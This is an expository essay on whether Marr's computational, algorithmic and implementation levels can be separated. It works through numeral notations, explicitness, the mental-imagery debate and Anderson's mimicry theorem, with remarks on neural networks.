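# Can the levels of analysis be separated? Representation, process and Marr's three levels

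## What are Marr's three levels, and what would separating them mean?

David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist best known for his work on vision. He proposed that fully understanding an information-processing system, whether a brain, a calculator or a computer program, requires understanding it at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and what physical form it takes. Cognitive scientists still use the scheme, and machine-learning researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks. They disagree about how far the levels can be separated.

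Marr was reacting to the neuroscience of his youth. Physiologists learned to record from single nerve cells around 1940, and the technique produced striking discoveries in the 1950s and 1960s. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fire most strongly when a small dark disc moves to and fro, and a live frog shown the same disc turns and snaps at it. Others later found cells in the cortex that responded to hands. By 1972 Barlow was arguing that a description of what single cells pass to one another is complete enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Marr at first shared the excitement, as he recalled in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of his book *Vision*. He had proposed that the cerebellum is a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million cells could learn over 200 patterns. But even if the theory was right, it didn't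 show how to program a mechanical arm. Finding a "grandmother cell", one that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, would not help much either. It would show that such a cell exists, but not why it exists or how a brain could build one out of simpler cells. Marr concluded that an analysis of the task itself was missing. He compared someone who looks only at neurons to explain perception with someone who looks only at feathers to explain how birds fly. The shape of a feather makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics.

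### The cash register

Marr introduced the levels with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The machine adds, which means it maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so 3 and 4 give 7. Addition has the same properties however the numbers are written. Order and grouping make no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and adding a number to its negative gives zero.

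The "why" takes more thought. Why should a register add prices and not, say, multiply them? Marr's answer was that shoppers already have firm expectations about a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect the total either.
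- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication breaks the rules, since a five-dollar item bought with nothing else would then cost nothing. Marr held that the four rules define addition uniquely, which is slightly too strong. They are the axioms of a commutative group, and other operations satisfy them too. A register that cubed the prices, summed the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four, but would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. Adding the rule that a one-cent item raises any bill by exactly one cent makes addition the only possible operation for bills in whole cents. Facts about shopping, and none about the machine, still determine which function the machine should compute.

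Later writers often drop the "why" from the computational level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, equates the level with a system's goal and its mapping from inputs to outputs. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist on the "why" and locate it in the system's surroundings. Their example is a brainstem network that turns signals for the eye's velocity into signals for its position. The network computes an integral because of a fact outside it, that the distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity.

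The algorithmic level describes how a computation is carried out. The description includes a representation of the input and output and an algorithm that turns one into the other. Marr defined a representation as a formal scheme that makes certain information explicit, together with rules for applying it. Cash registers, for example, usually use Arabic numerals and the method of addition that children learn at school. To add 37 and 25 this way, one first adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, for a total of 62. The choice of numerals affects which algorithms will work, since Roman numerals have no columns to carry between. But several algorithms can work on the same numerals, some faster and some more tolerant of errors in the data.

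The implementation level concerns the physical device. A child who adds with a pencil from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm that a cash register implements with wires and transistors. Marr also gave the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It played tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose. Marr described the three levels as coupled "but only loosely", and his critics have disputed this ever since.

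Marr's levels are levels of analysis, as Bechtel and Shagrir stress, rather than the biologist's levels of organisation, where a cell is part of an organ and an organ part of an animal. Carrying and transistors are not parts of addition in that sense. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, goes further and treats the levels as three kinds of question that one can ask about a system at any scale. A program in the language Lisp, for instance, can retrieve the first item on a list without specifying how the machine finds it. That step has its own algorithm in lower-level code, so what implements one program may be another program, with the hardware further down. The number three is not essential either. Marr and Poggio, in their 1976 memo *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had counted four "nearly independent" levels, with one for mechanisms and another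 for the hardware that realises them.

### Two questions about separability

"Can the levels be separated?" runs together two questions that need different answers.

The representation-process question arises entirely within the algorithmic level. The question is whether anyone can assess a claim about how a system represents something without assuming what the system does with that representation. Suppose an engineer opens an unfamiliar register and finds a row of wheels, each with ten positions. The row looks like a decimal number, but whether it is one depends on the mechanism. If a wheel passing from 9 to 0 moves the wheel on its left by one notch, that reading is a good one. If it moves the wheel on its right instead, the number runs backwards. If the wheels turn independently, they may hold a set of product codes rather than a single number. Marr held that the study of vision had to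 cover representation and process together.

The between-levels question is how much the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels depend on one another. In *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski interpret Marr as thinking that higher levels are largely independent of those below them. They doubt that anyone could find the brain's algorithms without studying the brain.

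Someone can answer yes to one question and no to the other. The school method of addition uses carrying, which works only on numerals with columns, so its representation and process cannot be separated, but the method works equally well with a pencil or with transistors. The opposite combination is also possible. A chip's circuitry might determine that it stores numbers in binary, and an engineer might learn this from the circuitry without yet knowing whether the chip adds its columns one at a time or all together. The hardware would then constrain the algorithmic level heavily, but the engineer could still learn the representation before the process. So an argument that representation and process are inseparable is not an argument against loose coupling, and evidence for loose coupling does not justify studying representations alone.

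### Three senses of "separable"

The word "separable" is itself ambiguous, and people who agree about the facts can differ over it.

Separating the levels may mean that one can be explained without the other. In McClamrock's example, a user can predict and explain a computer's answers to arithmetic problems without knowing anything about the electrical properties of semiconductors. This holds only while the machine behaves nearly enough like an ideal adder. The user loses little by ignoring the hardware if the machine goes wrong only on enormous numbers, but if it goes wrong on everything above 7, addition no longer explains much of what it does.

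Separating the levels may also mean that one can be investigated before the other. Bechtel and Shagrir discuss a pocket calculator whose symbols nobody understands well. Investigators who first realise that it adds are far more likely to work out its algorithm than investigators who start with the algorithm. So the task can be investigated first, but the example gives no reason to think that the algorithm can, and separability in this sense may hold in only one direction. Bechtel and Shagrir also raise the practical difficulty of finding out that the calculator adds. They think the clues come from its environment, and that Marr was too optimistic about how easy they are to find.

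In the third sense, the levels are separable if evidence can settle a question at one level while leaving a question at another open. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, consider a simple way to add: take 1 from the second number, give it to the first, and repeat until the second number reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds. People do the sum in under a second, and on one estimate the brain can perform about a hundred sequential steps in that time. So people do not add this way, but the evidence casts no doubt on the claim that they add. In a real case, experiments on human perception convinced Marr and Tomaso Poggio that their first algorithm for matching the two eyes' images in stereo vision was not the one the brain uses. They replaced the algorithm and kept the computational theory.

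In the addition example, though, the speed of people's answers counts against the million-step method only because neurons are slow. So while this evidence separates the algorithm from the task, which it leaves unchanged, it also ties the algorithm to the hardware.

Much argument about independence comes from confusing these senses. Chater and Oaksford were replying to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that the mind works by manipulating symbols and that its neural implementation is irrelevant to psychology. Chater and Oaksford point out that calling cognition "implementation-independent" can mean two things. The first is that a theorist can specify a mental process without mentioning neurons, just as a programmer can understand a program without knowing the machine it runs on. The second is that the neurons make no difference to the process. They assume everyone agrees that the second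 claim is absurd, because hardware affects how long a process takes, how reliable it is and how it fails after damage. A person can therefore accept that mental processes can be explained without mentioning neurons and still expect facts about neurons to bear on which psychological theory is true.

The same three senses of separation apply to representation and process. One might be able to say what the row of wheels stands for without describing the mechanism that turns them, to work out the code before looking for the procedure, or to find an observation that determines the code but leaves the procedure open. The third possibility seems the most doubtful, because two models of memory may combine quite different assumptions about representation and process and still make the same predictions for some of the cases they cover, as Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) observed in *Levels Indeed!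 A Response to Broadbent*.

### Where a neural network fits

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of simple units in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation. The first layer takes the input and the last delivers the output, and every connection between neighbouring layers has a number of its own, a weight. *Learning in Memristive Neural Networks* (2025) gives a standard form of the rule:

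$$a^{\ell} = \sigma(M^{\ell} a^{\ell-1})$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$, $M^{\ell}$ is the table of weights leading into that layer, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function applied to each unit's total. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each total. A common choice of $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With that choice, a unit with two inputs and both weights equal to 1 can add prices, producing 7 from 3 and 4. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. Large language models have billions of them. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

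The unit that adds two prices can be described in two ways that state the same fact but seem to belong to different levels in Marr's scheme. "Multiply each price by one and sum" sounds like an algorithm, though a very different one from adding digit by digit and carrying, since the unit has no digits and represents a price by the size of an activation. "Two connections, each of strength one" sounds like a description of the device.

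In 1985, Donald Broadbent argued that memory can sensibly be called distributed, or spread over many units, only at the implementation level, so psychological evidence had no bearing on whether it is. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that their network model specified how memory represents information and what procedures store and retrieve it, which Marr had assigned to the algorithmic level. The question remains unsettled. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) place a network's units, its circuits and the geometry of its activations at the implementation level, by analogy with neuroscience, but acknowledge that neural networks "blur the line" between that level and the algorithmic one.

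One difficulty is that the level a component belongs to depends on the system being explained. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) analyse DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. When they analyse the whole program, the algorithm is its method of learning from rewards, and the neural network is part of the implementation. When they analyse only the visual network, whose task is to reduce an image to a compact description of objects, the network's architecture is the algorithm and the processor it runs on is the implementation. This fits McClamrock's view that Marr's levels are questions to ask at any scale. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the related point that using a particular formalism does not commit a theorist to a particular level.

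Choosing a level does not by itself explain anything, either. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, regard it as a trivial use of Marr's scheme to call a trained network's activations "the representation" and its run from input to output "the algorithm". These labels fit any trained network, but they don't specify what the activations stand for or what procedure the arithmetic carries out. Davies and Khakzar assign these two questions to separate branches of research, one on the properties that a network represents and one on the operations it performs on them, and discuss whether a common framework could unite the two. This division depends on researchers being able to identify a network's representations without first knowing its algorithm.

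## Why did Marr say that vision cannot be studied as process alone?

Marr (1982) opens the General Introduction to *Vision* by saying that to see is to know what is where by looking, an answer he credits to the plain man and to Aristotle. He infers that vision is first of all an information-processing task, which involves finding out from images what is present in the world and where. But he adds that "we cannot think of it just as a process", because people who know what is where must have brains that can somehow represent that information, including colour, form, motion and detail. The study of vision therefore has to cover both how the brain extracts useful facts about the world from images and the internal representations that capture those facts and make them available for decisions about what to think and do. Marr holds that this "duality" between representing and processing information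 lies at the heart of most information-processing tasks.

The argument depends on the word "know". Barlow's frog, which snaps at a small dark disc, may need little more than a connection from its eye to its muscles. A person who sees a cup can reach for it, describe it, or remember the next day where it stood. These uses have little in common except the information they start from, so it makes sense to suppose that the brain puts that information into a form they can all use. In another version of the passage, published after his death in *Understanding vision from images to shapes* (Marr, 1987), Marr states more plainly that the brain must be able both to obtain the information from images and to represent it.

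According to Marr, psychologists of vision began to take the notion of a representation seriously only after 1971, when Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings of simple three-dimensional objects. People had to decide whether the second object was the first one rotated or a rotated mirror image of it. Their decision time increased linearly with the angle between the two objects, as if they turned a mental copy of one object step by step until it matched the other. Marr called this interpretation controversial and valued the experiment mainly because it raised the question of what form the mental copy takes. A theorist who describes the process of rotation but leaves out that form cannot say what each step changes.

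### Thirty-seven in three notations

When Marr defined a representation as a formal scheme that makes certain information explicit, he meant by "formal" only that there are symbols and rules for putting them together, so a musical score qualifies, and so does an alphabet. He called the result of applying a representation to a particular thing a description. Arabic notation is thus a representation, and "37" is its description of the number thirty-seven. (Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often call the individual pattern a representation too.)

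Marr's main example was numerals. The Arabic rule is to break a number into multiples of powers of ten and write the multiples in order, largest power first. Binary notation does the same with powers of two. Roman notation has letters for one, five, ten, fifty and so on.

$$37 = 3 \times 10^1 + 7 \times 10^0$$

$$100101_2 = 2^5 + 2^2 + 2^0 = 32 + 4 + 1$$

$$\text{XXXVII} = 10 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 + 1$$

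All three stand for the same number, but they differ in what a reader can easily tell from them. Two more numbers make the difference clearer:

| Number | Arabic | Binary | Roman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-seven | 37 | 100101 | XXXVII |
| Sixty-four | 64 | 1000000 | LXIV |
| One hundred | 100 | 1100100 | C |

In Arabic notation, every power of ten above 1 is a 1 followed by zeros, so 100 is easy to recognise as one. Powers of two have the same pattern in binary, where sixty-four is 1000000. Recognising 64 as a power of two from its Arabic form takes more work, such as halving it repeatedly and checking that every result is a whole number until one reaches 1. One can see from "37" that thirty-seven is not a power of ten, and from "100101" that it is not a power of two. Roman notation has a separate letter for each power of ten up to a thousand, but its powers of two (I, II, IV, VIII, XVI,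 XXXII, LXIV) have no common pattern. Marr concluded that every representation involves a trade-off, because making some information explicit pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover.

The notation also affects what one can easily do with a number. In Arabic numerals, the school method adds 37 and 48 with two column sums, 7 + 8 = 15 and 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, for a total of 85. In Roman numerals the problem is XXXVII plus XLVIII, and one method goes like this:

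1. Replace XL, which means ten less than fifty, with XXXX, so that every letter simply adds its value. The second number becomes XXXXVIII.
2. Pool the letters of both numbers and sort them: XXXXXXX VV IIIII.
3. Exchange the five I's for a V: XXXXXXX VVV.
4. Exchange two of the V's for an X: XXXXXXXX V.
5. Exchange five of the X's for an L. The answer is LXXXV, or 85.

The Roman method has more steps, but each is very simple. It requires only counting and exchanging, much like making change, and no memory of facts like 7 + 8 = 15. So Marr probably overstated the difficulty when he wrote that addition was not at all easy in Roman numerals. He had a better case with multiplication. To multiply 37 by 48, the Arabic method needs four products of single digits, while multiplying XXXVII by XXXXVIII letter by letter needs six times eight, or 48. Marr also named the notation as a key reason why the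 Romans did not develop mathematics as the later Arabic cultures did. This seems to give notation too much weight, since the Greeks developed geometry while also writing their numbers in letters.

Someone with an inconvenient notation can always convert to another, but this takes work. To turn 37 into binary, one divides by 2 repeatedly and keeps the remainders. The successive results are 18, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0, with remainders 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, which read from last to first give 100101. Another six divisions turn 48 into 110000. The binary sum is 1010101, which converts back to 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. This is far too much work for a single addition, but it can be worthwhile if there is a lot of arithmetic to do between the first conversion and the last. Marr described computer engineers as facing this choice, because electronic circuits suit binary while people supply and expect decimal figures.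 General-purpose computers of his day mostly converted. Business computers and pocket calculators mostly worked in decimal, with less efficient circuits, presumably because they did little arithmetic on each figure before displaying the result.

### How far does the algorithm depend on the representation?

Marr wrote that there is usually a wide choice of representation, and that the choice of algorithm "often depends rather critically" on the representation. He added that even for one representation, several algorithms can often carry out the same process.

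A little notation shows how the last two fit together. Let $e$ be the rule that turns a number into a numeral, and let $f$ be a procedure that takes two numerals and produces a third. The procedure adds correctly if, for all the whole numbers $a$ and $b$ that it has to handle,

$$f(e(a), e(b)) = e(a+b)$$

The condition applies to $e$ and $f$ together. If the decimal procedure is given the binary numerals 11 and 11, which mean three and three, it produces 22, which is not a binary numeral. So the procedure depends on the representation. Choosing $e$ determines which numeral $f$ must produce for every pair of inputs, but not the steps for producing it.

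With Arabic numerals, for instance, one can add 37 and 48 from the left instead of the right. Adding 30 and 40 gives 70, adding 7 and 8 gives 15, and adding 70 and 15 gives 85. This gives the rough size of the answer first, which helps anyone who may have to stop early. Several people can also add one column each at the same time and combine the results, which may save time on very long numbers. Marr noted that the choice among such algorithms may also depend on whether the hardware suits parallel or step-by-step processing.

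An algorithm does not determine the representation either. Adding from right to left with carries works in binary as well as in decimal, with a different table of digit sums and a carry at 2 instead of 10. Adding 48 to 37 by counting up one at a time works in any notation that has a rule for writing the next number, including Roman numerals.

Similar choices arise in vision. A theorist can describe the orientation of a surface by two numbers, $p$ and $q$, which give how fast its depth changes in the horizontal and vertical directions. The alternative is to give its slant, the angle by which it turns away from facing the viewer, and its tilt, the direction in which it does so. Each description can be worked out from the other, and the slant, for example, follows from

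$$\tan(\text{slant}) = \sqrt{p^2 + q^2}$$

A surface with $p = q = 1$ has a slant of about 55 degrees and a tilt of 45 degrees. A process that checks which of two surfaces is steeper can compare their slants directly, but if it had only $p$ and $q$, it would have to calculate $p^2 + q^2$ for each surface. A process that calculates the change in depth between two points on a flat surface is simpler with $p$ and $q$, because it only has to multiply each by the distance covered in that direction and add the results. Marr reports that Kent Stevens argued, from experiments on people, that human vision uses slant and tilt.

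### Explicit for whom?

Marr defines a representation without referring to anything that uses it. The rule for building a numeral specifies which symbols stand for a given number, and one can state it without knowing whether anyone will read the result. Yet his account of what the notations make explicit is entirely about use. He asks which properties are easy to discover and which are hard, and the answer seems to depend on who or what is trying to discover them.

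Herbert Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, distinguished informational from computational equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if the same information can be extracted from each with about the same amount of computation. For the whole numbers that all three can express, Arabic, binary and Roman numerals are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

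Simon's example is a rectangle ABCD whose side AB is twice as long as BC. A line EF cuts it into two squares, the diagonal AC cuts it into two triangles, and the problem is to determine whether EF and AC cross inside the rectangle. Someone with only a verbal description and the axioms of geometry must prove a theorem. With coordinates, they can place D at (0, 0) and B at (2, 1), so that EF lies on $x = 1$ and AC on $y = 1 - x/2$, and solve the two equations to find that the lines cross at (1, ½). With a drawing, they can see that the lines cross without a proof or calculation.

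Unlike Marr, Simon included processes in his definition of a representation, which he took to be a way of organising information together with the primitive, or fast, operations that one can perform on it. Suppose location 17 in a computer's memory holds the symbol X, location 18 holds the number 25, and location 25 holds the symbol Y. These form a list in which Y follows X only if the machine has an operation that reads the number in the location after X as an address and goes to that address.

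The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1990) examined what "explicit" means in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* The phrase "the cube root of 125" refers to 5, but not explicitly, because a reader has to work out the root. According to Pierre Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Kirsh argued that people tend to model explicit information on printed words, which have a definite place on the page and a definite meaning, keep that meaning when they move, and need no translation for anyone who knows the language. Kirsh thought this model put too much weight on what is physically visible. He instead tied explicitness to how quickly a system can access and use information. One of his conditions is that the system can read a symbol in constant time, meaning the time does not grow with the size of the case.

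By that standard, even Marr's example is doubtful. A reader can tell that an Arabic numeral is even by looking at its last digit, however long the numeral is. To tell that it is a power of ten, the reader must check that every digit after the first is a zero, which takes longer for longer numerals unless the reader can take in all the digits at once. People can do that with 100 but not with a 1 followed by forty zeros. And someone who knows the powers of two by heart recognises 512 as quickly as 100. What a numeral makes explicit therefore depends on the reader's abilities. It seems best to treat explicitness as a matter of degree, as Kirsh also suggests. Information is then more explicit for a reader the less computation that reader needs to extract it.

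Andy Clark took up the idea in *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), where he wrote of "the inextricability of code and process". He proposed to measure how explicit information is by how easily, and in how many ways, a system can use it. Steiner objects that this confuses a representation with the system's access to it. Some information in the brain serves only one specialised process, but Steiner wants to count it as explicit because it is physically present and has effects. Clark's view also makes stored information explicit when nothing is using it, which blurs the difference between what a system can access and what it is accessing now. Steiner proposes instead that a system explicitly represents something at a given moment if a distinct physical structure then occurs whose function is to carry that content.

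The point about specialised processes counts against Clark's demand for many uses, but not against the simpler idea that information is explicit for any process that can extract it with little computation. On that view, the output of an early stage of vision can be explicit for the next stage alone. Steiner's definition cannot account for Marr's trade-off. The numerals 37, 100101 and XXXVII all have the function of carrying the number thirty-seven, so under this definition all three represent it explicitly, and the differences that matter to someone doing arithmetic are lost. The definition also relies on processes, since Steiner picks out the structure that carries a content partly by its functional role. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) offers a compromise that keeps a requirement about structure but allows degrees of explicitness.

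One can say what a numeral stands for without mentioning a process, but saying what it makes explicit requires saying what its user can do quickly. It does not require describing the user's whole algorithm. Two clerks who can read single digits and add them will find the same things easy to tell from "37", whether they add from the left or from the right. So to judge how good a representation is, one may need to know only which basic operations the system has, and not the order in which it performs them. This assumes, however, that one already knows the rule $e$. Researchers know the rules for numerals because people agreed on them, but they have to infer the brain's rule from what the brain does.

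## Can behaviour reveal the representation if the process is unknown?

Psychologists spent much of the 1970s trying to infer from people's behaviour how the brain represents mental imagery, the experience of seeing something "in the mind's eye" when it isn't there, and ended up disputing whether this could be done. Behaviourists had distrusted reports of the experience, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, psychologists did not widely discuss it again until around the end of the 1960s. By then few psychologists doubted that people have mental imagery, so they argued mostly about the code the brain uses to represent it.

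Allan Paivio held that people have two codes, one visual and one verbal. Stephen Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz wrote a computer simulation in which an image was a set of points marking an object's two-dimensional outline. Their opponents, including Zenon Pylyshyn, John Anderson and Gordon Bower, thought that people store what they see and what they read in the same form, as propositions. A proposition in this sense is true or false, has parts that combine by explicit rules, and is more abstract than any sentence. "The knight attacks the king" and its French translation express the same proposition.

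Kosslyn asked people to imagine an object and then verify that it had some property. They took longer if he had told them to imagine the object small, as though the details of a small picture were hard to make out. Paivio asked people which of two things was larger, such as a lamp or a zebra, and they answered faster the more the two differed in size, whether they saw words or pictures. Pylyshyn pointed out ways memory differs from a photograph. Someone who forgets part of a scene tends to lose a meaningful part, such as the light fixture, rather than a corner of the view. People can also remember what was in a room without remembering where it was.

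### Anderson's thesis

Anderson, who had been a propositional theorist, concluded in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that the arguments on both sides failed for the same reason. He wrote that a claim about a representation is "impossible to evaluate unless one specifies the processes" that operate on it. He credited Pylyshyn with having already said that one should analyse "the pair (representation, process)", though Pylyshyn still thought propositions were the right code for imagery.

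Kosslyn found that people take longer to report the details of an object when they imagine it small. A mental picture with a limited grain would explain the delay, but so would a propositional model in which a person who imagines something small activates fewer propositions about it. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz called the second explanation ad hoc. Anderson replied that the first was no better, since nothing about pictures as such requires a small one to have the same grain as a large one. Both explanations need an extra assumption about how the mind uses its code.

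Pylyshyn's observations about forgetting also fail to rule out pictures. Anderson described how a memory of a chessboard could consist of several overlapping pictures of parts of the board, linked by strings of words such as "knight attacks king". Someone who forgot one of the pictures would lose a meaningful part of the scene, and someone who forgot a link would remember two parts but not how they were arranged. A picture would lose detail in the way Pylyshyn's argument requires only if it faded evenly all over, and that is an assumption about process.

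Kosslyn and Pomerantz also argued from efficiency. They said that a map and a chart of the distances between cities contain identical information, but that a map is better for telling whether three cities lie on a straight line, and a chart is better for finding the length of a flight from New York to Los Angeles to Miami. Anderson noted that the information is not quite identical, since nobody can work out from the chart which way is north. He also pointed out that the chart can show whether three cities lie on a line. If the distances between them are 300, 400 and 700 miles, they do, because the two shorter distances add up to the longest. And someone who finds addition hard but has a string marked off in miles may do better with the map when finding the length of the flight, so which format is more efficient depends on the user's tools.

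### The mimicry theorem

Anderson then argued that what had happened in these cases could happen in nearly all of them. Suppose a model $M$ of some mental task has an encoding process $E$, which turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal representation, a process $T$ that transforms one internal representation into another, and a decoding process $D$ that turns a representation into a response $R$. With one transformation,

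$$R = D(T(E(S)))$$

An experimenter who has only behavioural data knows the stimulus, the response and the time between them.

Now take a second kind of representation, and let $f$ be a rule that translates representations of the first kind into the second. (In the discussion of numerals, $f$ was a procedure. Here it is only a translation.) The rule must be one-to-one, which means that no two representations share a translation, and both it and its inverse $f^{-1}$ must be computable. A theorist can then build a second model, $M^*$, from these processes:

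$$E^* = f \circ E \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1} \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

The small circle means that the process on its right is applied first. So $T^*$ translates a representation back into the old code, applies $T$, and translates the result into the new code.

To see that the two models behave identically, suppose that $M$ is in some state $x$ and $M^*$ is in the corresponding state $f(x)$. After one transformation, $M^*$ is in the state

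$$T^*(f(x)) = f(T(f^{-1}(f(x)))) = f(T(x))$$

which is the translation of the state that $M$ is now in. The two models start in corresponding states, because $E^*$ encodes every stimulus as the translation of $E(S)$, and they stay in corresponding states however many transformations follow. Finally, decoding gives

$$D^*(f(x)) = D(f^{-1}(f(x))) = D(x)$$

So $M^*$ gives the same response as $M$ to every stimulus, after the same number of steps. (The same move works in a neural network, where one can apply an invertible linear map to the activations and undo it in the weights that read them.)

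Anderson's main condition, which he called the preservation of internal distinctions, is that representations that differ in the old code must also differ in the new one. The new code may contain further distinctions that its processes don't have to use. A detailed code can therefore always mimic a coarse one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the reverse. If the translation works in both directions, either code can mimic the other, and the two are informationally equivalent in Simon's sense.

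Anderson thought that suitable translations were easy to find. To translate a representation, one can find a stimulus that would produce it and encode that stimulus in the new way, which makes $f = E^* \circ E^{-1}$. He required only that both encodings be "primitive recursive", which means that they belong to a very large class of computations whose running time has a bound that one can work out in advance. It followed that virtually any theory has at least one rival, in which the mind stores a copy of the stimulus and leaves all the interpreting to later processes. However, this method covers only representations that some stimulus would produce directly, so the theorist has to find separate translations for any other internal states in the model.

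Matching reaction times requires a further assumption. The theorem guarantees only that $T^*$ can work by translating back, applying $T$ and translating forward, which would take longer than $T$ alone on the same machinery. Anderson therefore assumed that $M^*$ could translate quickly and carry out $T$ faster than $M$ does, so that the whole sequence takes as long as $T$ takes in $M$. The same must hold for encoding and decoding. He acknowledged that knowledge of the brain might rule out such speeds, but nobody knew enough about the brain to do so.

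### Doubling a number and turning a letter

A small case shows how the construction works. Suppose that one machine stores a number as it is and doubles it by multiplying by 2. Given 8, it answers 16. A second machine stores the logarithm of the number to base 10, so that $f(x) = \log_{10} x$. It encodes 8 as 0.903. The guaranteed form of $T^*$ turns 0.903 back into 8, doubles it and takes the logarithm of 16. But this always comes to the same thing as adding the logarithm of 2:

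$$0.903 + 0.301 = 1.204 \qquad 10^{1.204} \approx 16$$

The second machine can therefore double numbers without multiplying. Anderson stressed that his theorem proves only that some suitable $T^*$ exists, and that a much simpler one may do the same job.

The case also shows how the conditions can fail. Zero has no logarithm, so the second machine needs a special symbol for it. If that machine keeps only three decimal places, it stores both 1,000 and 1,001 as 3.000 and cannot distinguish them. The first machine can, so an experimenter who tried large enough numbers would see a difference.

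Anderson's own example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard (1973), who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was a normal letter or a mirror image. As with Shepard and Metzler's drawings, people generally take longer the further they have to turn the letter.

In the imagery model, the mind represents the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, for filled and empty cells. Encoding leaves the stimulus unchanged, and each transformation rotates the grid by a small angle. The model has to use some feature to detect when the letter is upright, before it has recognised the letter. Decoding then compares the upright grid with a stored one and gives a positive answer if enough cells match.

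The propositional model describes the letter as a list of line segments. An R has six: two stem halves of 20 units each, two short horizontal lines of 10, a half-circle of 31 and a leg of 23. Further propositions give the angles between the lines, and the direction of each corner or endpoint from a pivot halfway up the stem. Below, the directions for the upright R are Anderson's, in degrees anticlockwise from due right, and the other two columns follow from them.

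| Point | Upright R | Tilted 10° anticlockwise | Upright mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Top of the curve | 63 | 73 | 117 |
| Bottom of the curve | 0 | 10 | 180 |
| Foot of the stem | 270 | 280 | 270 |
| Foot of the leg | 315 | 325 | 225 |

Turning the letter changes only these five numbers in the description. The guaranteed $T^*$ would draw the letter as a grid, turn the grid and analyse it into lines again, but subtracting ten degrees from each direction has the same effect. A letter tilted by 60 degrees needs six subtractions, the same as the number of grid turns. Decoding then compares the description with a stored one, and the mirror image does not match because three of its directions differ.

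Kosslyn and Pomerantz objected that a propositional model gives no reason for mental rotation to be gradual. Turning a description upside down should be especially easy, since this only requires swapping left with right and top with bottom, yet people take longer to turn a letter by 180 degrees than by 45. Anderson answered that a computer program can turn a grid by 180 degrees in one step as easily as by 1 degree, so small steps are an added assumption in either model. He found the propositional model more plausible, though he called this a subjective estimate.

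### Does the translation exist, and is the rival believable?

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn replied to Anderson, who answered them in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth argued that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected, among other assumptions, that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and that a propositional model deserves as much credence as an image model because it can account for the same data. He argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and he thought that analog image models differ from propositional ones in this way.

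The letter R shows why it matters whether $f$ exists. Anderson assumed clean displays and a small repertoire of line types. Suppose instead that two printed R's differ by one stray dot. The grids differ, but a program that analyses both into six segments may produce the same description, and then no translation can recover the dot. If people can tell the two letters apart, the six-segment model fails. A propositional theorist can restore the distinction by using one proposition for every cell, such as "the cell in row 3, column 5 is filled". This code certainly has a translation, so it guarantees mimicry, but in this example it is not the code that made mimicry look plausible. Turning a letter on a grid of 100 by 100 cells now means revising up to 10,000 propositions instead of changing five numbers.

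In his 1978 paper, Anderson already conceded that some representations fall outside the guarantee. He assumed, though, that propositions can express everything in a picture, and he believed that his critics accepted this too. He also endorsed the worry that two models with matching operations hardly differ. He thought that, at a useful level of abstraction, a system that uses pictures need not behave differently from one that uses propositions.

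A more serious weakness of the guaranteed $T^*$ is that it begins by translating back into the old code, so a propositional model that uses it must rebuild the picture at every step. It's then hard to see in what sense the model does without pictures. The machine that stores logarithms has the same problem if it turns 0.903 back into 8 before doubling, but not if it adds 0.301. A real rival to a theory therefore needs a process that works directly on the new code, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists. Anderson said he had always found a simpler process in the actual cases he examined, but this is evidence only about those cases.

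Pylyshyn thought that theorists have less freedom to choose the process than Anderson allowed. Over the following years he developed the view that a model must rest on a fixed set of basic operations, and that theorists need independent evidence for what those operations are. He proposed that a basic operation must not vary with what a person knows or wants. For example, if people turn an imagined object gradually because they know that real objects turn gradually, the gradual rotation reflects their knowledge and reveals nothing about the medium in which they imagine. He also denied that the possibility of a rival theory makes the truth indeterminate, since physicists don't give up their best theory because someone might one day think of another that fits the data. Anderson can reply that his theorem shows how to construct the rival. But as long as that method relies on translating back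 and forth, the original theory has a good claim to be preferred.
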